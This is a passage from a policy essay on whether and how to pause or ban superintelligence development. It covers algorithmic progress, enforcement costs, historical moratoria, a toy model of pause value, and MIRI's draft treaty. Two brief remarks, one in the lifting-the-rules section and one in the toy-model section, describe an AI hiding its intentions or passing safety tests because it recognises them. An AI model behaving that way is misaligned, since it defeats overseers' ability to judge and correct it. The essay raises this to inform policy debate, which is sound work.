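where *F* is the compute used in training and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute. They attributed the rest of the rise in capability among the leading models to better algorithms. On average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

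Only three families had enough data, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. In the example, that means anything from 33 years to just over two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It puts the improvement at 16 to 60 times a year for matching a capability that somebody else has already reached. Critics reply that much of that figure comes from a few models that used compute unusually wastefully.

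There is also evidence that progress is slower for people with small budgets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than doubled each year. At that rate, the cost in the example would take about ten years to fall to $10,000.

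The difference may arise partly because many innovations help little, or even hurt, in small training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A hobbyist might not benefit much from a trick that saves a large company millions. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only about $10 of computing at Barnett's price, so their results may understate what somebody could do with $10,000.

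### Whether a ban would slow research too

All these rates come from years in which companies invested heavily in AI, and a ban would cut off most of that money. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that if a ban raised the price of chips tenfold, far fewer people would buy them, and manufacturers would have much less reason to keep making them cheaper. Barnett assumes in his calculation that hardware prices keep falling at their historical rate even while governments suppress the industry.

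Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that people chose not to develop, replied to Barnett and others in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). He predicts that algorithmic progress would also slow dramatically during a long pause because capital and talent would move to other industries.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, so that a slowdown in one slows the other. They assume this link rather than demonstrate it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

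(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

This formula can be used to estimate what the last row of the table would require. Stretching the halving time of algorithms from nine months to four years means slowing progress by a factor of 5.3. If research labour stayed the same, governments would have to cut researchers' compute about fortyfold. If labour and compute shrank together, cutting each by a factor of about 5.3 would be enough. Closing the large AI laboratories would reduce both.

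The best evidence on Barnett's side comes from a safety advocate with the same surname, Peter Barnett of MIRI. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examines 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He reports that researchers could have made about half of these innovations with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic research dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as legal limits.

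His figures cover only successful, published experiments, so the true requirements may have been higher, although researchers who are short of compute also learn to use less. The compute used to develop each new innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed hardly any. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to around 1,000 H100s, so a cap might have a considerable effect by then, even though it would have had little in 2017.

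Peter Barnett's count also leaves out salaries. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used a single machine with eight chips, but Google paid them to do research. A ban that ended research jobs like theirs would probably have delayed the Transformer even if anyone could have bought the machine.

The controls needed on research therefore depend on how much governments want to slow it. They could close the leading laboratories and forbid companies to fund this kind of work, which would require inspectors and courts but no secret police. They could also keep a register of advanced chips, check where the chips are, and build counters into them to limit how much each owner computes. Restricting publication would be more intrusive. American law provides a precedent by treating certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody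 produces it, but AI research overlaps with ordinary statistics and software engineering, so a censor would have to interfere with a lot of harmless work. If better data matters as much as Patel and Han found, the censor would have to consider collections of text too.

Only an attempt to stop all progress, including experiments people run on their own computers, would require something like the enforcement Matthew Barnett describes. He moves quickly from "halt" to "police state", and most of the time gained in the last row of the table comes from slowing research rather than halting it.

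### Technologies that people have held back

According to Heninger, regulators held back nuclear power in the United States by adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, while the rest of society carried on. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Its share has instead been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, and after 1978 nobody in the country started building a new plant until 2013. Heninger suggests that somebody told in 1978 how little would be built might have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian government was responsible.

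He gives three other examples. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Regulators have almost eliminated trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. When a researcher in China edited the genes of human embryos that became children, the authorities arrested him. These cases are evidence against a common accelerationist assumption, that only overwhelming force can stop people from pursuing something useful.

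Some of these examples are weaker than others. One commenter on Barnett's essay blamed the cost of nuclear plants mainly on badly managed construction projects. If that is right, nuclear power is not an example of regulators holding back a profitable technology. Heninger himself points out that the Soviet Union signed the treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. That would be a very bad precedent for an AI ban if a single violator could defeat it.

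Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel, and both sides can use it. After 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell thought only a world government could prevent nuclear war, and for a time he favoured threatening Moscow with attack to get one. Barnett tells this story to warn against giving up one's usual principles because of a new danger. But Russell's mistake was to think that a dangerous technology made world government necessary, and Barnett's own argument comes close to repeating it. On the other hand, the world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to about ten countries, whereas a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one country built it.

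Readers of Heninger's essay cited bans on alcohol, drugs and pirated films as failures. One observed that people can produce these things secretly and with few resources. Training a frontier model is currently more like building a nuclear plant, since it takes a huge investment and a site that is hard to hide. If training becomes cheap enough, it will be more like distilling spirits. A finished model is only a file, so it can already spread like a pirated film. Heninger recognises this difference, arguing that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread.

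He also admits that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that regulation within existing institutions might also hold back AI research for 50 years, but that a 1,000-year ban would need something more dramatic. The two disagree much less about the next 50 years than their essays' titles suggest.

Over the longer period, Heninger doubts that a police state would do better than ordinary rules, because any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it. He thinks the Soviet Union failed at this. But a worldwide police state might last longer, for the reasons Caplan gives.

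Some people fear a future without AI for reasons that have little to do with tyranny. Heninger quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who estimated that if nobody ever builds advanced AI, there is an over 50 per cent chance that humanity will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but added that short, carefully designed pauses could still help. Heninger replies that progress would continue in other fields, and that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at only about 1 in 30 over the next century. A reader objected that 50 years is long enough for most of the people he loves to die of old age. For someone who expects AI to cure ageing, that is a strong reason to oppose even a ban that threatens nobody's liberty.

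### Whether states would keep the ban at that price

A commenter on Barnett's essay called global totalitarianism "extremely unlikely" and thought a pause would raise the risk only slightly. The commenter argued that people and states would almost certainly rather drop the pause than live under such a regime, and found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

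Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of people already live in closed autocracies, that Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled some of the most influential states of the last century, and that governments have grown enormously in 200 years. He also cited Bostrom's observation that human societies have merged into larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to international organisations. This is good evidence that a country can fall under tyranny, which nobody in the exchange had denied, but much weaker evidence that the whole world could. Today's autocracies are separate states, often rivals, and none of them can make the others obey a ban on AI.

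If the commenter is right, a ban would probably collapse before it became oppressive. Barnett had anticipated this, writing that his argument could be read as showing either that an indefinite ban isn't feasible or that it would be terrible, and that it counted against the ban either way. Nora Belrose makes both objections in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thinks the world is unlikely ever to establish an effective global pause and, citing Barnett, that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

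These objections weaken each other as predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that states abandon nine out of ten indefinite bans as soon as enforcement gets harsh, and that half of the remaining bans lead to a global police state. The risk of tyranny from starting a ban is then 5 per cent. The more confident accelerationists are that somebody will defect, the lower they should estimate that risk to be. A ban that collapses might still do other harm, by wasting years or leaving the most reckless country in the lead.

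Other commenters thought a taboo could make much of the enforcement unnecessary. They argued that nobody needed a police state to prevent human cloning, and that states could combine a strong norm against advanced AI with controls on hardware. Barnett agreed this was possible but thought it unlikely. Well-funded companies are already trying to build AI, and he expects it to become cheaper than cloning a person and to bring far greater rewards. Ordinary people feel no disgust at chatbots, and they play video games on the same kinds of chips that AI uses. One rich person would need to succeed only once, because others could then copy the result.

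A more basic disagreement is over whether a country would gain anything by breaking the ban. One critic argued that a country could grow rich from advanced AI only if it could control the technology, in which case it would have solved the problem that justified the ban. If it could not, the critic said, defecting would be suicide, and even a dictator does not want to lose power to a machine. Barnett answered that nations often take risks they know about, as with fossil fuels, and that people will never fully agree on how dangerous AI is. His argument is stronger, because a government's temptation to cheat depends on what it believes about AI, whether or not it is right. Supporters of a long pause also accept the need for enforcement. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, from the same debate, concedes that some people will pursue the research in secret if they get the chance, and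 that relying purely on laboratories' word would eventually get everyone killed.

### Relaxing the rules as safety improves

A ban gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, but safety research may advance in the meantime. A commenter suggested that by the time a ban became very hard to maintain, researchers might understand alignment well enough for society to lift it carefully. Another participant compared this with banning nuclear tests while letting laboratories continue the work needed for better power plants. On this view, governments would permit particular kinds of AI as experts found ways to use them safely, and might never have to choose between a police state and unrestricted development.

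Barnett asked how anyone would know that researchers had done enough. He expected many people to say at every point that they had not, and he saw no prospect of proving a new system safe, because a deceptive AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. That is a good objection to a law that requires proof. But governments approve medicines and aircraft without proof or unanimity, and Barnett himself wrote that if society decides to proceed at some point, "it will do so against the wishes of many people". A ban could therefore be lifted without a consensus, provided that somebody has the authority to accept the remaining risk and the public can replace them if they never do.

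Safety research might also fall behind, for example if learning to control a superintelligence takes a century but training one becomes affordable in a decade. States would then face the choice Barnett describes, between harsh enforcement and letting people build something nobody can control.

### The argument in 2026

Barnett's point about algorithms looks stronger than it did when he made it. The nine-month halving he cited implies a 2.5-fold gain each year, while Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.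 That is less than 100 times the 10^24 operations that Barnett thought might eventually be enough for human-level AI.

The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because unmonitored computers might soon be powerful enough to matter. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Kaplan had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Governments could still find a data centre big enough for 10^26 operations, but the margin is smaller than many people had assumed.

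AI can now do some of the research as well. Tadepalli discusses an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that AI caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that the share is under half after accounting for the company's growing research compute. Either figure weakens Heninger's expectation that research would fade as talented people found other jobs, since anyone with a good open-weight model could use it to develop better algorithms. The model would still need compute to run and to carry out experiments, so limits on chips would slow this research too.

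Barnett's claims that defectors would gain a great deal and that training will keep getting cheaper therefore stand. His argument that this leads to a police state is much weaker. It holds if governments try to prevent advanced AI for many decades, fail to slow research by milder means, find no safe way to relax the rules, and then choose surveillance over giving up. Each is possible, but a ban that ended after 20 years would involve none of the last three.

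The start date also matters. In the example, a ban that starts today and slows both chips and algorithms keeps the cost of training above $10,000 for about 30 years. If governments first allow three more years of sixfold gains in algorithms, the same ban keeps the cost above that level for less than ten years. People who think the world may someday need a ban, and who fear the policing a late one would need, therefore have a reason to prefer an early one.

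## A temporary pause

People who want to ban advanced AI early, while a ban is still easy to police, have to ask for it before anyone knows how dangerous AI will be. Safety advocates defend a pause by appealing to option value, since governments can lift a pause but nobody can undo human extinction or take back control from a superintelligence. This argument works only if people learn something useful during the pause and governments then lift it.

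### How much delay is worth accepting

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years in developing advanced technology if it reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. Settling them a few decades later would therefore lose a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would lose all of it. By the same calculation, a ten-year pause in AI would be justified if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

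In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett points out that this conclusion assumes that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one, that the distant future counts as much as the present, that it doesn't matter if other people replace everyone now alive, and that the delay won't change what sort of civilisation eventually spreads through space. Barnett finds that last assumption odd, because people who think human values are so fragile that an AI could easily lose them should also expect humans to drift away from them over a million years.

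Bostrom's calculation also creates a problem for supporters of a pause, because people who never resumed development would lose the chance to settle the galaxies just as surely as if they had died out. A one-percentage-point risk that a pause becomes permanent is then as bad as ten million years of delay, so a utilitarian who accepts the calculation should care far more about whether a pause ends than about how long it lasts.

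### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who speaks only for himself, makes a more cautious case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks safe development depends on how fast people learn to make AI safe, how well they can judge the risk, and whether they can slow down when they need to. Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down. He says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those cases.

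Carlsmith begins with an ideal world in which restraint works perfectly and stops when it should. Even there, delay would postpone the benefits of a safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of losing control of AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades, because they would make the easiest discoveries first.

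By the same arithmetic, governments should end a pause when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify the delay. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast it is falling, and those who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. He also warns that other dangers may grow during a pause, for example if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons.

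He is less confident about the real world. He doubts that states could keep up a pause for decades, largely because algorithms are so hard to police, but thinks a large coalition could manage at least a few years. He worries most about plans that merge AI development into a single project or rely on one country's military supremacy. He worries less about national regulation, since the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. In his view, a good system of restraint would let safety research continue and include a procedure for approving each new step, which most plans for a complete halt leave for later.

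Carlsmith most firmly recommends "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to stop before deciding whether to do so. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, made a similar plea to Canadian members of parliament, saying in testimony published on openparliament.ca that building an off-switch does not mean shutting down all AI development. He wants states to be able to agree to stop advancing the frontier, and to check and enforce the agreement, but he admitted that they lack the political will. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while they build the capacity to deal with it. They think some measures would reduce the risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

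A stop button of this kind might consist of a register of large computing clusters, a staff of experts who can test models, and a law on who may order a halt and for how long. Somebody could misuse it, as they could the surveillance network that Bostrom suggested a state might hold in reserve, but a register of data centres does not let officials listen to anyone's conversations. A more likely abuse is a government threatening to shut down a company whose models produce criticism of it. Courts and a time limit on every order would give some protection if the government obeyed them.

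### People who are alive now

Bostrom returned to the question of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and got a very different answer. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. For them, he writes, developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them. In his simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises their life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 97 per cent. If people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would let them live for 1,400, a 3 per cent chance of success gives them 42 years on average.

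The gamble looks worse in Bostrom's more complicated models, in which safety improves over time and each extra year of life may matter less than the one before. Carlsmith explains that the best delay still tends to be a few years at most, even if the initial risk is 99 per cent, because it depends on how quickly the risk falls. Under many assumptions, the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An accelerationist who quotes the paper against all restraint omits its recommendation to pause.

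In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests are at stake, as he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom had guarded against some of this criticism. In a note to the forum version of the paper, he says that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that finding the best date overall would require considering other factors too. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he apparently added that he wouldn't endorse its stance all things considered.

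Carlsmith calls it a "glaring omission" to ignore future people. He also thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, because someone with 40 years left loses a fortieth of them annually. The actual death rate is less than a third of that. Using the lower figure makes a delay much less harmful, although it understates the risk to an ageing population over the longer term.

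Some advocates of acceleration leave out the far future for a different reason: nobody can predict it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, they say, so it is absurd to accept large and certain losses now for benefits in a billion years. They add that an AI that killed everyone might then build its own civilisation. That would be terrible for 8 billion people, but it would not leave the universe empty as an asteroid strike might.

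This view still allows some pauses. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then allow 60 million deaths, but if it lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, it would save 800 million lives on average. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would allow 600 million deaths and save 80 million lives on average. Both calculations depend on a guess about how quickly AI would end disease, which is also hard to predict. Anyone who ignores the far future also loses most of the reason to fear permanent stagnation, because the billions of years without progress no longer count. The remaining harm is that people alive now would die at ordinary ages.

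### Whether anyone would end it

The researcher Katja Grace finds it hard to believe that a pause would last forever. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a list of quickly written opinions from November, Grace (2026) compares people who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they never get warm again. She argues that forever is a long time, and that later generations are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as people think. Her earlier AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also lists the worry about a permanent pause among objections, phrased as a question about whether people are supposed to wait until the sun swallows the Earth.

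Her reply is good against stagnation, as long as later generations are free to choose. It doesn't help against tyranny, because people under a ruler they cannot remove may remember AI and still have no say in whether it is developed. She also assumes that the person is on fire, which accelerationists deny.

Three weeks later, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong took the opposite view. Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI advances only because computing gets cheaper and investors spend more, and that this spending depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI research becomes scarce, leaving only the steady improvement of chips to drive progress. Reversing the title of a well-known book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Wolajacy writes that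 "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

AI funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, in what became known as AI winters, and it recovered both times. Even if funding didn't recover after a pause, falling chip prices would eventually restart progress. Suppose investors were willing to pay for only a hundredth of the computing needed for the next big advance. If the price halves every two and a half years, the advance becomes affordable in about 17 years. That delay would matter, because many people would die in the meantime, but it is far from permanent stagnation. Better algorithms would shorten it, and if training ever becomes as cheap as Barnett expects, AI can return without large investors.

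Barnett explains more convincingly how a pause might drag on. Researchers would keep having ideas and manufacturers might keep making chips, so AI could improve very suddenly once the pause ended. Politicians would foresee this and keep extending the pause, which would make the eventual jump bigger. People who fear for their jobs or prefer things as they are might also defend the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

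Some supporters of a pause want it to last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a global pause, "hopefully lasting decades", which people could use for research or "fortify" so that it can continue indefinitely. He considers this the plan that offers the best chance of survival. Accelerationists therefore have good reason to ask for an end date. Other supporters would end the pause under certain conditions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes pausing research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible. If they succeeded, he would want many years of slower progress.

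Carlsmith thinks a decision never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doesn't consider it a real possibility because he expects restraint to be too imperfect to last. Only a regime strong enough to stop people from evading a pause could make it permanent, so the risk of permanent stagnation is closely tied to the risk of a police state.

### A toy model

The disagreement can be put into numbers. Let *p* be the risk of a lasting catastrophe if companies build superintelligence now, including any tyranny that AI itself makes possible. Let *q* be the same risk if they build it after a pause, and *s* the chance that the pause ends in permanent stagnation or tyranny. Give a good future a value of 1 and all the bad outcomes a value of 0. Building now is then worth 1 − *p*, and pausing is better when

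(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*, or *s* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

But permanent stagnation may not be as bad as extinction. The last column of the table shows the results if people consider stagnation half as good as a successful future.

| Risk if built now | Risk after a pause | Pausing wins if *s* is below (stagnation worth 0) | Pausing wins if *s* is below (stagnation worth 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
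| 50% | 30% | 29% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 5% | 3% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving would start in the top row, since he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). If a pause could reduce that to 30 per cent, it would be the better choice even with a one-in-four chance that nobody ever lifted it. Someone who starts at 5 per cent would have to be nearly certain that the pause would end before choosing it. Grace's claim that too much regulation matters far less than too little is therefore right given Irving's estimate, but not given everyone's. The third row shows that a high risk is not enough to justify a pause, because if researchers learn little while they wait, even a small chance that the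 pause never ends outweighs the benefit.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had earlier reached a conclusion consistent with the bottom of the table. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

Nobody can measure *s*. Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government is small compared with the thresholds for high risks. But a pause might raise that chance, and his estimate does not cover the possibility that free societies stop developing AI.

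The formula also works for ordinary deaths if *s* is the chance that a person dies during the pause. Over five years, that chance is 3.7 per cent at the death rate Carlsmith uses and 11.9 per cent at the rate Bostrom uses. The limit in the second row is 11.1 per cent, so existing people should accept the pause at Carlsmith's rate and refuse it by a small margin at Bostrom's.

In the model, a stop button does better than an immediate pause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and that tests would reveal this half the time. A government that stops only after a failed test would pause in one case out of ten. If there are no false alarms, going ahead would have been fatal in all of these cases, so even a permanent pause would be no worse. But somebody could use the button to establish a tyranny. If half of the pauses became permanent, the button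 would be worth building only if the chance of this was below about 6 per cent. The result also depends on the tests, and an AI that can tell when it is being tested might pass them even if it was uncontrollable.

### Four earlier moratoria

Barnett divides moratoria on technology into those that governments or scientists lifted quickly, such as the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and those that became indefinite bans, such as the one on human cloning. He cites German nuclear power as an example of a short pause that grew longer.

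In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create dangerous bacteria. Scientists observed the moratorium voluntarily, without government enforcement. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the biomedical research in the United States, issued rules for the laboratories it funded in 1976. It later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

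Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It could enforce the pause only by withholding grants, so privately funded laboratories could carry on. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing such experiments. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A government can evidently start another pause after ending one, which makes ending one less risky.

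Human cloning became a public concern in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and many countries made it a crime. California passed a five-year moratorium in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. These bans remain in force mainly because most people find human cloning repugnant, cloned animals often die early, and hardly anyone stands to make money from it. Governments enforce the bans through ordinary criminal law and the supervision of doctors.

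Germany's nuclear shutdown is the best example for people who doubt that a pause would be temporary. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Angela Merkel's government had the country's seven oldest reactors shut down for three months, and they never reopened. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel had delayed the closures only in 2010, so the accident restored a policy that many voters already supported. After a power company challenged the 2011 order to shut its reactors, German courts ruled the order unlawful.

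The pauses that ended had influential scientists who wanted to resume and someone responsible for writing the rules for doing so, while the pauses that lasted had majority support. None of the four required a police state, and a parliament could still repeal any of the bans, so none is an example of the permanent outcome that *s* stands for. Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that a law to pause AI should require a named body to draw up conditions for restarting and set a date by which lawmakers must vote again. Without those provisions, people who benefit from the pause can keep it going by doing nothing.

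### A moratorium on data centres

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres in the United States and impose strict controls on chip exports. To enforce the building ban, officials would mostly have to refuse permits and inspect large construction sites. Companies could keep using the data centres they have, so the pause would be incomplete. If better algorithms now account for most of AI's progress, as Kaplan wrote, frontier AI would keep improving, though probably more slowly.

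In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht (2026), who works on international AI policy, argues that even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a temporary pause. He thinks AI development has gone better than anyone had reason to expect. Progress depends on visible infrastructure, which gives people some time to react. Several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause ended the boom, someone would eventually resume development, perhaps a government laboratory or an autocracy. This is a stronger objection to the option-value argument than the fear that development would never resume, because a government that lifts its pause can't restore the conditions that existed when the pause began.

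Leicht also thinks the policy would be ruined by the politics of passing it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, but moderate Democrats called the idea "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. To pass, such a bill would need the support of people worried about jobs, the environment and inequality, who have more political weight than people worried about extinction. Politicians would want a victory before the next election, so they would pass the domestic ban and leave the difficult international treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries outside the ban.

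Supporters of a pause replied that Leicht treats it like reshuffling a deck and hoping for a better hand, when its purpose is to improve the situation. They see the competition he welcomes as dangerous because it pushes companies to take risks. They also expect American security officials to resist a pause that binds only the United States, which would lead the president to veto it or negotiate with other countries. They asked what Leicht would do if the audits he recommends found a system too dangerous. His plan begins with transparency and independent testing and ends with "surgical policy interventions" that he does not specify.

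Leicht conceded that he had not explained the comparison with cards well enough. He doubted that today's AI companies could survive a pause financially. But he thought many others would still pursue advanced AI, since they now know it is possible, and that some would look for methods that are harder to detect. He also thought it unlikely that security officials would have enough power to delay a popular pause for months or years of negotiation but not enough to prevent it.

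He is probably right that knowledge would outlast the companies, which is another reason to doubt that a pause would be permanent. His argument about chips and researchers going abroad is harder to judge. Researchers can move within weeks, but a rival country would need years to build comparable data centres, and the bill's export controls would make chips harder to get. The critics' question about audits is fair, because a government that finds a dangerous system needs some legal power to stop it. That supports a stop button more than halting construction now.

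Leicht mentions that Dean Ball, another critic of pausing, thinks a pause by the United States alone would have "unconscionable consequences" for Americans' rights and liberties. A ban on new data centres would not do this by itself, but the danger would grow if the ban failed to slow AI because researchers were leaving, and the government then tried to stop them from working abroad. The government would have much less reason to do so if the countries they might move to had also agreed to pause.

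## An international treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, says he told the backers of a proposed national ban on data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country. He instead wants a treaty under which states would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

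His organisation, MIRI, has published a draft treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The halt would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and admit that no government is ready to sign. But accelerationists and safety advocates have mostly argued in the abstract about the powers that a serious attempt at a worldwide halt would need, and the draft lists them.

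### Limits on training

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join for security and access to chips, or under pressure from sanctions. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the main nuclear treaty.

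The rules for developers depend on how many operations they use to train a model:

- Up to 10^22 operations, they need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they have to submit their code and data for review in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the training in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, states have to prohibit the training. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10^23.

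The technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical AI or self-driving cars. Without an exception, a university group would need the consent of both governments' inspectors to buy a little over $10,000 of computing, at the 2023 price Matthew Barnett used.

The cap is far below what leading companies use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the cap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, but could still be up to 100 times over it. In 2025, between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded the cap. Companies could keep running those models, so the treaty would stop the frontier from advancing without taking away the AI people already use.

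Under a fixed cap, developers could still train better models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could use 10^24 operations to train a model that would have required 3 × 10^24 a year earlier. The larger figure is about what DeepSeek-V3 took to train, and Scher and colleagues described that model as near the state of the art in August 2025. The technical body could lower the cap to compensate, but it would then have to supervise more projects, including smaller ones.

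Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so such a limit would account for progress that a compute cap misses, though not for what a model learns later through reinforcement learning.

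### Who would be watched

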